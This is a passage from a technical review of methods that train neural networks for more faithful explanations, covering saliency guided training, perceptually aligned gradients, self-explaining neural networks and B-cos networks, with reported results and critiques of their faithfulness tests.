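The text experiments used recurrent networks and deletion tests of faithfulness. On film reviews, removing the words with the highest gradients lowered the predicted probability by 0.240 after saliency guided training and by 0.200 after ordinary training. Keeping only those words lowered it by 0.013 after saliency guided training and by 0.042 after ordinary training, where a smaller loss is better. The changes were smaller on two other text datasets. These tests favour the method somewhat, because it trains the network to give similar predictions when low-ranked words are missing. The difference in behaviour is real, but an ordinary network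 might do worse merely because it was not trained on incomplete text.

The test on ten synthetic time-series datasets was stricter because Ismail and colleagues knew which values contained the signal. The table shows the precision with which the highest-ranked inputs matched those values, minus the precision of random rankings.

| Network | Gradient, ordinary training | Gradient, saliency guided | Integrated gradients, ordinary training | Integrated gradients, saliency guided |
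|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.106 | 0.168 | 0.233 | 0.291 |
| Recurrent network with attention over inputs | 0.060 | 0.118 | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| Plain recurrent network | −0.113 | −0.119 | −0.083 | −0.024 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | −0.062 | 0.061 | 0.044 |

The transformer's maps became slightly less precise and captured almost the same share of signal values as before. Its gradients remained worse than random rankings. The gains in convolutional networks are therefore weak evidence that a language model would improve too.

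*AttnGen* (2026) adapts the method to DNA sequences but replaces the gradient with learned attention weights, which avoids the extra backward passes. The paper does not address whether input gradients become more faithful.

### Guided Backprop as a target

Torres Figueroa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning Paradigm for Interpretable Gradients*, train the plain gradient to resemble the cleaner map that Guided Backprop produces. Their loss is

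L − λ · cos(∇L, ∇ᴳL),

where ∇ᴳL is the Guided Backprop map and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. They treat ∇ᴳL as a constant, so training moves the plain gradient towards it and not the reverse. Each step takes five passes through the network instead of two.

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 73.42 to 72.86 per cent for ResNet-18 but rose from 59.43 to 62.36 per cent for MobileNet-V2. When each image was multiplied by its GradCAM map, which blacks out the unimportant parts, the average drop in confidence fell from 30.16 to 28.09 per cent for ResNet-18 and from 44.64 to 40.89 per cent for MobileNet-V2. When the most important pixels were deleted step by step, the maps did slightly worse than before in most cases.

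These tests are meant to measure faithfulness and have the usual weakness of deletion tests, but they evaluate GradCAM and related maps. For the input gradient, which is what the method trains, Torres Figueroa and colleagues show only example pictures with slightly less noise. The effect also doesn't grow steadily with λ. As λ rose from 0.001 to 10, the average drop for ResNet-18 moved up and down between 28.09 and 30.53 per cent, and at one setting it was worse than with ordinary training. Some of the improvement could be chance variation between training runs.

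Guided Backprop is a doubtful target. It failed the randomisation tests on ordinary photographs, and Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, cite a proof that it partially reconstructs the image in a way unrelated to the network's decision. It did well in Binder and colleagues' occlusion test, so the evidence is mixed. But a network trained to make its gradients match Guided Backprop may only produce gradients that trace edges, which would look like an improvement to anyone judging by eye.

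### Does robustness cause readable gradients?

Researchers call gradients perceptually aligned if they match what people see as relevant. The usual check is to change an image step by step along the gradient for a class and see whether it starts to look like that class. An ordinary network's gradients only make the image grainy, while those of an adversarially trained network add recognisable features of the class. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) shows that such features also appear in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the input, so adversarial training is not the only way to get perceptually aligned gradients.

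Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tried the reverse. They trained networks to have aligned gradients, without any adversarial examples, and then attacked them. Their loss adds

λ Σₖ [1 − cos(∇fₖ(x), gₖ(x))],

where fₖ is the output for class k and gₖ is a target direction. One simple target is r − x, where r is a single, arbitrarily chosen image of class k. A better-founded target comes from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Such a model estimates the direction that makes an image more typical of class k and the direction that makes it more typical of images in general. Subtracting the second from the first gives an estimate of the gradient of log p(k | x).

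The results below are for CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5.

| Network | Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18 | One-image target | 79.46 | 46.63 |
| ResNet-18 | Diffusion target | 78.56 | 55.39 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 86.79 | 60.82 |
| Vision transformer | Ordinary | 80.51 | 0.87 |
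| Vision transformer | One-image target | 78.06 | 15.47 |
| Vision transformer | Diffusion target | 85.75 | 61.02 |
| Vision transformer | Adversarial | 72.81 | 42.99 |

Training the gradient with the diffusion target lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 15 points but raised the vision transformer's by five. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the transformer benefited from regularisation because it is highly flexible and CIFAR-10 is small, so the gain may not carry over to transformers trained on far more data.

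Ganz and colleagues conclude that alignment and robustness each lead to the other. But it isn't clear that resemblance to human perception made the networks robust. The direction r − x, from an image x to one arbitrary picture r of a dog, is a poor description of what makes an image look like a dog, yet training towards it gave ResNet-18 most of the robustness gain. Because r − x changes slowly as x changes, training towards it also favours a smooth gradient, and smoothness could account for much of the robustness. Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by eye and did not test whether the maps were faithful.

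Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation that makes the question of cause less pressing. Realistic images lie on a curved surface, called the image manifold, that fills only a tiny part of the space of all pixel values. At any image, the gradient splits into a part along the manifold and a part pointing off it. If these parts have lengths 3 and 4, the off-manifold part makes up 16/25, or 64 per cent, of the squared gradient. Srinivas and colleagues prove that for very small random noise, this share equals the share of the network's squared response that comes from off-manifold noise. Having a gradient that lies along the manifold is then the same property as being robust off the manifold.

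Their account of how training produces this property is less rigorous. A gradient penalty splits into

λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖².

The network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell classes apart, so reducing the first term raises the prediction loss. Reducing the second term does not, because the training images all lie on the manifold. If the norm of the gradient's off-manifold part shrinks from 4 to 1 while that of the part along the manifold stays at 3, the off-manifold share of the squared gradient norm falls from 64 to 10 per cent.

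Experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fit this account. As Srinivas and colleagues strengthened the regularisation, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell first, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. With still stronger regularisation, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradient most resembled a diffusion model's estimate at intermediate regularisation strengths, so the most robust networks had neither the most readable gradients nor the best accuracy. However, the diffusion model is a stand-in for an ideal classifier, and the comparison measures visual similarity, not faithfulness.

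Kim and colleagues tested whether adversarial training also makes the gradients more informative. As in Shah and colleagues' test, they trained new networks on images with the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels removed, this time using CIFAR-10. They compared the results with removing pixels at random. With one exception, training against stronger attacks gave better rankings, but it lowered accuracy on normal images.

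Srinivas and colleagues also divide an image into the signal, which carries information about the label, and the distractor, which does not. They prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier highlights only the signal. When they added a letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor, the ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training widened this gap considerably. This fits the cleaner maps that Shah and colleagues obtained on BlockMNIST.

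However, a shortcut counts as signal under this definition. If a hospital's tag predicts pneumonia in the training data, an ideal classifier for that data uses the tag, and the classifier's gradient highlights it. A smoother gradient may make the tag easier to spot on the map, but the training does not discourage the network from using it.

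## Training a network's own explanation to match its gradient

Gradient penalties change a network, but its explanation still has to be computed afterwards. A self-explaining network computes an explanation as a step towards each prediction, so training can compare the explanation with the gradient. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) designed such a network by generalizing a linear model. In a linear model, each coefficient gives the size and direction of one feature's effect, and the effects add up. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola kept the addition but let a neural network compute new coefficients for each example.

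Their design has a concept encoder h, which turns the input into a few numbers called concepts, and a relevance network θ, which takes the same input and computes a weight for each concept. In an image classifier, one concept might measure how strongly a diagonal stroke is present. The output is the sum of the products:

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = Σₖ θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

The explanation consists of the concepts and their weights, called relevances. A classifier computes separate relevances for each class, and f is that class's logit. When the inputs are already meaningful to a reader, as in a table of medical measurements, the encoder can pass them on unchanged, so h(x) = x.

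Writing the output as a weighted sum of concepts does not by itself explain how the network computed it. If two concepts both equal 1 and the output is 6, the relevances could be (6, 0), (0, 6) or (100, −94), since each pair sums to 6. Any function F can be written in this form. With h(x) = x, setting θ(x) = F(x)x/‖x‖² makes the sum equal F(x) for every nonzero input, so an opaque network could compute F by any means and then convert the result into a weighted sum. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that, without further constraints, the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

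### Deriving the penalty

A coefficient in a linear model is also a derivative, because it gives the change in output per unit of input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted θ(x) to act in the same way, as the derivative of the output with respect to the concepts. If the relevances were constant, the chain rule would give

∇f(x) = θᵀJ_h(x),

where J_h is the encoder's Jacobian. When the relevances vary with x, the two sides differ. The penalty is the size of the difference:

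‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖.

Training adds λ times this penalty to the prediction loss, which requires double backpropagation. The penalty allows the network to be very sensitive to a concept as long as the concept's relevance is equally large, whereas Drucker and Le Cun's penalty pushes the gradient towards zero.

The simplest case has one input, with h(x) = x and θ(x) = x². The output is then x³ and its derivative is 3x².

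| x | Stated relevance | True derivative | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 8 |

At x = 1, a reader who took the relevance as a coefficient would expect raising x by 0.01 to raise the output by 0.01, but the output rises by about 0.03. The relevance leaves out the change in θ itself. By the product rule,

f′(x) = θ(x) + xθ′(x),

so the mismatch is xθ′(x), and the penalty favours relevances that vary slowly. With θ(x) = 1 + 0.1x², for example, the stated relevance at x = 1 is 1.1, the derivative is 1.3 and the mismatch is only 0.2.

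With several concepts, the mismatch for input i is

Σₖ hₖ(x) · ∂θₖ/∂xᵢ.

The encoder's derivatives cancel out, so the penalty measures the gap between the ordinary gradient and the gradient computed with θ held fixed. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, which reports a later re-implementation, describes the penalty in much the same way. The penalty does not directly limit how fast the concepts change.

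The sum can also be small while the relevances change quickly. If two concepts both equal 1, and a change in the input raises one's relevance at a rate of 5 and lowers the other's at the same rate, the mismatch is zero. Concepts with values close to zero contribute little, however fast their relevances change.

An encoder could satisfy the penalty by doing the whole classification itself. If each concept were already the logit of one class, the relevances could be constants, and the explanation for a 7 would be that the image scores highly on "sevenness". To discourage this, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained the encoder as part of an autoencoder, which must reconstruct the input from the concepts, so that the concepts keep the relevant information. They also added a sparsity penalty so that few concepts are active at once. To give each concept a meaning, they showed the reader the training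 images that activate it most.

### The original experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested the method on MNIST digits, several small tabular datasets and COMPAS, which contains defendants' demographic data and a commercial algorithm's scores for their risk of reoffending. They used learned concepts for images and the raw inputs for tables.

On MNIST, accuracy was 99.11 per cent without the gradient penalty and 98.7 per cent at λ = 1, the strongest setting. The network reached 82.02 per cent on COMPAS, compared with 78.54 for logistic regression, and 78.56 per cent on CIFAR-10, which the paper describes as normal for a network of that size. One CIFAR-10 error shows how the explanations are meant to be used. The network classified a deer as a ship, and its explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer".

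To measure stability, they searched near each input x for the point x′ that maximises

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

A low value means that the relevances change little compared with the concepts. On COMPAS and a breast-cancer dataset, stronger penalties made the relevances more stable but lowered accuracy somewhat, although a moderate penalty often raised accuracy slightly, probably by acting as ordinary regularisation. On their poster, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give results for one image of a 7. The self-explaining network scored 0.01, integrated gradients 0.91, gradient times input 1.36 and LIME 6.23. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input.

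These scores aren't in the same units, because the denominator is a distance between concepts for the self-explaining network and a distance between pixels for the other methods. Multiplying every concept by 10 and dividing every relevance by 10 would leave the predictions unchanged but make the score 100 times lower. An encoder that changes abruptly also improves the score by making the denominator larger. The comparison between penalty strengths avoids both problems, because the concepts in those two tabular datasets are the raw inputs, whose scale doesn't depend on the penalty.

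They tested faithfulness by removing features and correlating the drop in the predicted class's probability with the relevance scores. They removed a learned concept by setting its relevance to zero. By construction, this lowers the logit by θₖhₖ, so the test largely repeats a calculation the network already makes. Changing the concept in the image itself would also change the relevance network's input, so all the other relevances could change.

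### A replication and two attacks

Graduate students Hussain, Hoenes, Bardarov and Elbaghdadi re-implemented the method from scratch in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2020). Their accuracy was close to the original, at 98.9 per cent on MNIST and 80.9 per cent on COMPAS according to the project's code repository. But as they strengthened the penalty, accuracy fell considerably more than Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had reported.

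They also found that few explanations made sense, and that the ones that did were not typical. They judged this by eye, and say it would be too harsh to call the original results invalid. But they argue that showing the images that activate a concept most is arbitrary, since the images that activate it least might suggest a different meaning. Sparsity limits how many concepts are active but doesn't stop one concept from mixing, say, thickness and roundness. They also point out that a relevance means little without its concept's value, because a positive relevance lowers the output when the concept is negative.

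Their remedy, DiSENN, keeps the gradient penalty but replaces the autoencoder with a β-VAE, a probabilistic version that encourages concepts to vary independently. A reader can then raise or lower one concept and see how the reconstructed digit changes. This made the concepts easier to interpret, but some still overlapped. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, which also used β-VAEs, reports smoother concepts and accuracy similar to the original design's for λ from 0.0001 to 1, but no clear reduction in overlap.

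Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked the encoder, which the penalty leaves unprotected. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on MNIST, then altered an image of a 9, changing no pixel by more than 0.3. The image's concepts, which form half of the explanation, came to resemble those of a 2, although the network still classified it as a 9 and the relevances hardly changed. Across the test set, an altered image's concepts were typically closer to those of an image from another class than an unaltered image's concepts were to those of its nearest neighbour in its own class.

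They also attacked a network that compares each image with 15 learned prototypes and weights the distances by constant relevances, which make both the gradient penalty and the stability score exactly zero. Yet in one example, the prototype closest to an image of a 2 changed from a 2, at a distance of 0.23, to a 0, at a distance of 0.94. The network still classified the image as a 2. A small change to an image can therefore overturn the explanation even when the stability score is perfect. Zheng and colleagues suggest adversarial training of the encoder, or a separate limit on how fast the concepts can change.

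*SENNs and Adversarial Robustness* (Pepe, D'Antonio and Dimitrov, 2025) instead measured accuracy, on 1,000 digits. Noise derived from the encoder's gradient looked like parts of digits and reduced accuracy at lower levels than noise derived from the relevance network's gradient. The relevance network's noise had little effect on accuracy until it changed pixels by about half their range, which is no longer a subtle change. The experiment doesn't test whether the explanations stayed accurate.

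### Stability where the output changes sharply

Requiring similar inputs to have similar explanations assumes that the model's output depends on their features in similar ways. Suppose a patient's risk increases as body temperature rises above or falls below normal, so that f(x) = |x|, where x is the deviation from normal. The correct relevance is −1 below normal and +1 above it. For two patients with deviations of −0.1 and 0.1, the relevances differ by 2 and the inputs by 0.2, so the stability ratio is 10. At −0.01 and 0.01 it is 100. These ratios indicate extreme instability, even though the explanation is correct everywhere except at zero, where the derivative doesn't exist.

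The gradient penalty is less restrictive here. Since θ is constant on each side of zero, xθ′(x) is zero on both sides. If the network's θ is continuous, it has to change quickly from −1 to +1, but x is almost zero there, so the mismatch stays small. This depends on where the scale puts zero. If the same temperatures were in degrees above absolute zero, the turn would come at a large x. With a single input, the relevance has to equal f(x)/x, which is close to zero near the turn, while the true slope is −1 or +1. The penalty would then push the network to flatten the turn, making its predictions less accurate.

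A sharp decision boundary doesn't always cause this problem. If the logit is 10x, the predicted probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73 as x goes from −0.1 to 0.1, but the logit's slope is 10 throughout, so a constant relevance describes it exactly. Stability is a reasonable requirement here, but it conflicts with accuracy when the logit's slope has to change abruptly, as when a rule applies only beyond a threshold or one input reverses the effect of another.

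Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared the explanations for two people in COMPAS whose records differed only in whether they were African American. With the gradient penalty, the two explanations were more consistent. If the unpenalised network did weigh the other factors differently by race, an auditor would want to see that. The penalty could remove the difference by making the network treat the two people more alike, which would be an improvement. But the relevances could also become more alike while race still affected the prediction through the encoder or a remaining mismatch. Changing the race variable and measuring the output would help distinguish these cases.

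### What the explanation leaves out

Even accurate relevances describe only the last step of the computation. They give each concept's weight but not how the relevance network arrived at it. In the original experiments, the relevance network θ was always more complex than the encoder h. For CIFAR-10, the encoder had two convolutional layers and the relevance network had five, so the explanation left out much of the computation. Making θ simpler moves more of the computation into the encoder, whose concepts then need their own explanation. B-cos networks also summarise each prediction as weights that depend on the input, but they obtain those weights from the layers that make the prediction instead of from a separate relevance network.

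Using the raw inputs as concepts removes the encoder problem. Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues (2024) did this in *CoxSE* for survival analysis, which predicts how soon an event such as death will occur. Their network computes a relevance for each of a patient's measurements. The sum of the measurements, weighted by their relevances, is the logarithm of the patient's risk relative to a common baseline. They kept the gradient term and chose its weight by cross-validation. The scores below are the percentage of patient pairs that each model ranked in the right order.

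| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | CoxSE | Chosen weight of gradient term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear | 67.67 | 67.68 | 67.68 | 0.5 |
| Synthetic, squares | 50.07 | 75.30 | 75.29 | 0.000003 |
| Synthetic, squares and an interaction | 50.01 | 77.92 | 77.93 | 0.00001 |
| Blood protein study | 78.33 | 78.45 | 78.57 | 0.00004 |
| US cancer registry | 80.05 | 84.35 | 84.37 | 0.00001 |

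CoxSE matched the ordinary network on every dataset, but cross-validation selected a substantial weight for the gradient penalty only where the true function was linear. A strong penalty would worsen the fit on the second dataset, where the true log-risk is f = 3x₀² + 2x₁² + x₂². The products of each input and its derivative sum to 2f, but the products of each input and its relevance must sum to f, so no relevances that reproduce this function can equal its gradient. Alabdallah and colleagues note that a very large weight turns the network into a linear model.

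They found CoxSE's explanations more stable than those of an ordinary network explained by SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, and attribute this to the gradient term. But the term's weights were so small that the architecture or other regularisation may explain the result. Comparing different kinds of model doesn't isolate the term's effect.

Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, also kept both the raw inputs and the gradient term. Their network decides which base stations a phone should connect to, using 13 inputs such as signal strength. With λ = 0.001, its average return was 1.805, compared with 1.803 for an ordinary network and 1.428 for the best simple rule. Stronger penalties lowered the return but made the explanations fall into clearer groups. The relevances agreed well with gradient times input,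 but this is weak evidence that they are faithful, because the penalty trains them to do roughly that. Nowosadko and colleagues acknowledge that the relevance network remains opaque and that λ needs tuning for each problem.

### Successors without the gradient term

Other successors have dropped the comparison with the gradient. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) replaced θ(x) with constants. Each class has a weight of +α, 0 or −α for each of 50 features, and on average five of a class's weights are nonzero. The derivative of a constant is zero, so the mismatch is always zero and the penalty is unnecessary. Dropping the penalty also let the method scale to ImageNet, where its accuracy was 74.3 per cent, compared with 76.1 for an ordinary ResNet-50. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the figures were 85.9 and 86.7 per cent.

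Having fewer features than classes discourages "sevenness" concepts, because several classes have to share each feature. The researchers also planted a shortcut by matching bird species to particular backgrounds in training, then broke the match in testing. Q-SENN's accuracy was 67.3 per cent, compared with 39.4 per cent for the ordinary network. An earlier model with the same kind of sparse final layer but unrestricted weights reached 64.1 per cent, so sparse, shared features probably account for most of the gain. Q-SENN's final layer is easy to read, but its features come from a deep network that the explanation doesn't describe.

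Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, kept a relevance network but trained the concepts to be consistent instead of penalising the gradient mismatch. They measured consistency as the overlap between the sets of concepts for two images of the same class. The original design scored 0.61 to 0.81 on digits and 0.21 to 0.31 on photographs and drawings of objects. Their network scored 0.89 to 0.94 on digits and 0.47 to 0.71 on objects. Its higher scores are unsurprising because they trained it for consistency, but the original design's low scores on objects support the doubts about its concepts raised in the replication.

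*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) explains a prediction with a subset of the input instead of a weighted sum. The network selects the subset through a second output. Training requires the prediction to stay the same when other values replace the rest of the input, and a further penalty keeps the subset small. Like saliency guided training, this compares predictions on real and masked inputs. The explanation identifies which inputs are enough for the prediction, but unlike a relevance, it doesn't give the direction or size of their effects.

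## Building networks whose weights align with their inputs

In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) changed the basic unit of an image classifier so that the classifier doesn't need the separate relevance network of a self-explaining network. Training aligns these units' weights with patterns in the input, so the weights themselves can explain a prediction.

### The B-cos unit

The weighted sum in an ordinary unit equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w), so it depends on the lengths of the two vectors and on the angle between them. A B-cos unit rescales the weight vector to length one, written ŵ, and multiplies the result by an extra power of the cosine:

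B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1).

With B = 1 the unit is linear. The larger B is, the more the unit suppresses inputs that lie at an angle to the weights.

With w = (1, 0), x = (3, 4) and B = 2, the input has length 5, the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Because ŵ has length one, the output can't exceed the input's length of 5, and it reaches 5 only if w points in the same direction as x. An ordinary unit can also increase its output by lengthening its weight vector, but a B-cos unit can do so for a given input only by turning the vector toward x.

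A unit receives many inputs and can't align its weight with all of them, so its total output can be higher when the weight follows a pattern they share. Suppose a class contains the inputs (4, 3) and (4, −3), which share only their first entry. With B = 2, the weight (1, 0) gives 3.2 for each input, a total of 6.4. Aligning the weight with the first input instead gives 5 and 0.39, a total of 5.39.

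The weights align only if the loss function rewards large outputs. Böhle and colleagues used binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It rewards a high logit for the correct class, whereas ordinary cross-entropy rewards only that logit's lead over the others. Since every layer's output is bounded in the same way, a high logit requires aligned weights throughout the network. This pressure to align comes from the architecture, so training needs no gradient penalty or double backpropagation. But the pressure favours any pattern that recurs in a class's images, including shortcuts. Several units in one of their networks responded to watermarks.

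### Two ways to divide one output

To explain the output of 1.8, Böhle and colleagues hold the cosine fixed. The weight vector is then 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0), and multiplying it by the input gives contributions of (1.8, 0). The ordinary gradient also includes the effect of each input on the angle. It is (0.984, −0.288), which gives contributions of (2.952, −1.152).

| | First input | Second input | Sum |
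|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine frozen | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Gradient times input | 2.952 | −1.152 | 1.8 |
| Loss of output when that input becomes 0 | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 |

Both methods give contributions that add up to the output, so the sum can't be used to choose between them. The gradient's contributions add up because doubling the input doubles the output without changing the angle. Removing one input at a time doesn't identify the right method either, because each method is accurate for only one input. The frozen version is exactly right about the first input but assigns zero to the second, although setting that input to zero turns x towards the weight and raises the output to 3. The gradient is nearly right about the second input but far too high for the first.

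The two methods agree when the weights are aligned. If c is the cosine and is positive, the gradient is

B c^(B−1) ŵ − (B−1) c^B x/‖x‖,

and the frozen weight is c^(B−1) ŵ. When c is 1, x/‖x‖ equals ŵ and both expressions reduce to ŵ. Alignment pressure should therefore shrink the disagreement, though it can't remove it while a unit has to serve many different inputs.

### A stack of units as one matrix

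A layer of B-cos units multiplies its input by a matrix whose rows are the frozen weight vectors. Suppose the first layer has weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). At x = (3, 4) their cosines with the input are 0.6 and 0.8, so the layer outputs (1.8, 3.2). A second-layer unit with weight (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.991 with (1.8, 3.2) and outputs 3.61. Multiplying its frozen weight, (0.595, 0.793), by the first layer's matrix gives the single vector (0.357, 0.635). Applying this vector to the original input (3, 4) gives contributions of 1.07 and 2.54, which again sum to 3.61.

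For L layers, with aⱼ the input to layer j, the same multiplication gives

f(x) = W(x)x, where W(x) = W_L(a_L) … W₂(a₂)W₁(x).

One backward pass with every cosine held constant computes the row of W(x) for a class. Golden's detached Jacobian applies the same idea to language models that were not trained for it.

A ReLU network also has an effective matrix for each input, but usually with a bias term left over, so f(x) = W(x)x + b(x). Removing the biases lets W(x)x account for the whole output. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that in some small networks the biases made up most of the difference between the two highest logits, which no map of W(x)x would show. The effective weights of a ReLU network also generally don't resemble the input, according to *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the B-cos design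 to graphs.

They also extended the design to transformers by freezing the attention weights and the normalisation. W(x) then reproduces the class logits, except for the contribution of the position embeddings. Like other frozen-attention methods, it leaves out a token's effect on the attention weights.

### Accuracy and localisation on images

On CIFAR-10, a network made only of B-cos units with B = 2 reached 91.5 per cent accuracy. Giving each unit two weight vectors and passing on the larger result raised this to 93.2 per cent, about the same as a standard 56-layer network. As B rose from 1.25 to 2.5, accuracy fell from 93.8 to 92.4 per cent while the maps became better at locating objects. The extra operations made training and inference up to 60 per cent slower than in ordinary networks of the same size.

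To measure localisation, Böhle and colleagues joined photographs of different classes into a grid and computed the share of each class's positive attribution that fell on the photograph of that class. The 2023 results for ImageNet are below. A map that spread its scores evenly would get 11 per cent for the first three networks, which were tested on grids of nine photographs, and 25 per cent for the vision transformers (ViTs), which were tested on grids of four.

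| Network | B-cos accuracy (%) | Change from ordinary version | Localisation of W(x)x (%) | Integrated gradients, B-cos network (%) | Integrated gradients, ordinary network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | −0.2 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6 | −0.8 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 77.5 | −5.0 | 69.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| ViT, tiny | 60.0 | −10.3 | 69.8 | 57.6 | 39.8 |
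| ViT, base | 74.4 | −0.9 | 74.6 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
| ViT, base, with four convolutional layers first | 77.1 | +0.3 | 86.5 | 57.9 | 42.0 |

Most convolutional networks and large transformers lost little accuracy, but the smallest transformer lost more, as did ConvNeXt, whose training recipe other researchers had tuned for the ordinary version. In the last two columns, the same method, integrated gradients, located objects better in the B-cos version every time, which suggests that the network itself changed.

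Weight alignment may not account for all of the improvement in localisation. *How to Probe* (2025) trained classifiers on top of frozen pretrained networks, using either ordinary or binary cross-entropy. Binary cross-entropy improved localisation for both conventional and B-cos networks. For one transformer, the gain was 15.7 percentage points with one explanation method and 0.7 with another. A fair comparison between B-cos and conventional networks therefore requires training both with the same loss.

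Some B-cos networks, despite having no bias terms, also learned to use the edges of the image to add a large positive amount to every class's logit, then used the object to subtract from the logits of the wrong classes. The maps faithfully showed bright edges, which was little help to a reader. This is a real case of the problem Srinivas and Fleuret described, in which a function of the input is added to every logit. Subtracting the average logit before computing the map made the object visible again. Böhle and colleagues preferred to change the training targets so that the optimal logit for a wrong class was zero rather than a large negative number, which removed the bright edges.

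*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) uses B-cos units in image generators. *FaCT* (2025) combines them with sparse autoencoders to compute how much each learned concept contributes to a logit.

### Converting pretrained networks

Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, and most developers start from a pretrained network. An ordinary network is close to a B-cos network with B = 1 and added biases, so developers can convert it starting from its existing weights. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) set B to 2, removed the biases and fine-tuned the network.

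In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) report that image networks converted to B-cos networks yield explanations as good as those of B-cos networks trained from scratch, with much less training. They adapted this conversion to BERT and two related language models. They removed the tanh function from the prediction head and every bias from the network, including those in the normalisation and attention blocks. They replaced the linear layers with B-cos layers that kept the pretrained weights, set B to 1.5, and fine-tuned directly on the task with binary cross-entropy for five epochs. A token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the matching part of W(x).

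The three tasks were sorting news by topic (AG News), classifying film reviews (IMDB) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). Accuracy dropped by about one percentage point or less on AG News and HateXplain, but fell from 94.06 to 89.85 per cent on IMDB. Pretraining on Wikipedia for 20 more epochs after the conversion raised IMDB accuracy to 91.75 per cent.

To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens and measured the average drop in the predicted class's probability, in percentage points. The table shows the results for BERT. LIME and Shapley sampling both mask tokens many times, while DecompX tracks each token's contribution through the layers.

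| Network and explanation | News | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, LIME | 44.95 | 51.45 | 22.64 |
| Ordinary, Shapley sampling | 43.96 | 58.29 | 44.86 |
| Ordinary, DecompX | 52.16 | 57.94 | 44.86 |
| B-cos, LIME | 57.99 | 70.05 | 40.84 |
| B-cos, W(x)x | 64.22 | 75.33 | 59.66 |

LIME scored 13 to 19 points higher on the B-cos network than on the ordinary one. Masking therefore seems to disrupt the B-cos network more easily, whichever method picks the tokens, so part of its lead over the ordinary network does not come from better explanations. Within the B-cos network, W(x)x still beat LIME by 5 to 19 points. Wang and colleagues call the advantage consistent across models, but there are exceptions, such as hate speech with the RoBERTa model, where Shapley sampling scored 51.54 on the B-cos network and W(x)x scored 51.33.

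Five graduate students also rated explanations for 50 short texts from 1 to 5 on how easy they were to understand and how well they matched human reasoning. They rated the B-cos explanations significantly higher on both than explanations from three other methods applied to ordinary BERT. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations seem to people, not how faithfully they reflect the model's computation.

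### Too much alignment pressure

A larger B can align some weights better while leaving others poorly aligned. Wang and colleagues measured the cosine between inputs and weights in every B-cos layer on 100 texts about hate speech. With B = 1.5, the cosines were generally higher than in the ordinary network. With B = 2.5, the best-aligned input-weight pairs improved further, but other pairs aligned very poorly. The researchers suggest that some weights had specialised in particular patterns and no longer fitted the others.

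A unit that receives two equally common, perpendicular inputs of length one shows why this could happen. A weight halfway between the inputs has a cosine of 0.707 with each, and its total output over the two is 1.19 if B is 1.5 and 0.84 if B is 2.5. A weight aligned with one input produces no output for the other, so its total is 1 in both cases. The halfway weight therefore has the larger total when B is below 2, and the aligned weight does when B is above 2.

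In the hate-speech model, raising B from 1.5 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 78.1 to 73.6 per cent and the masking score from 59.6 to 27.1. The explanations became so sparse that most tokens scored almost zero, which left little basis for ranking the tokens. On images, by contrast, localisation kept improving up to B = 2.5.

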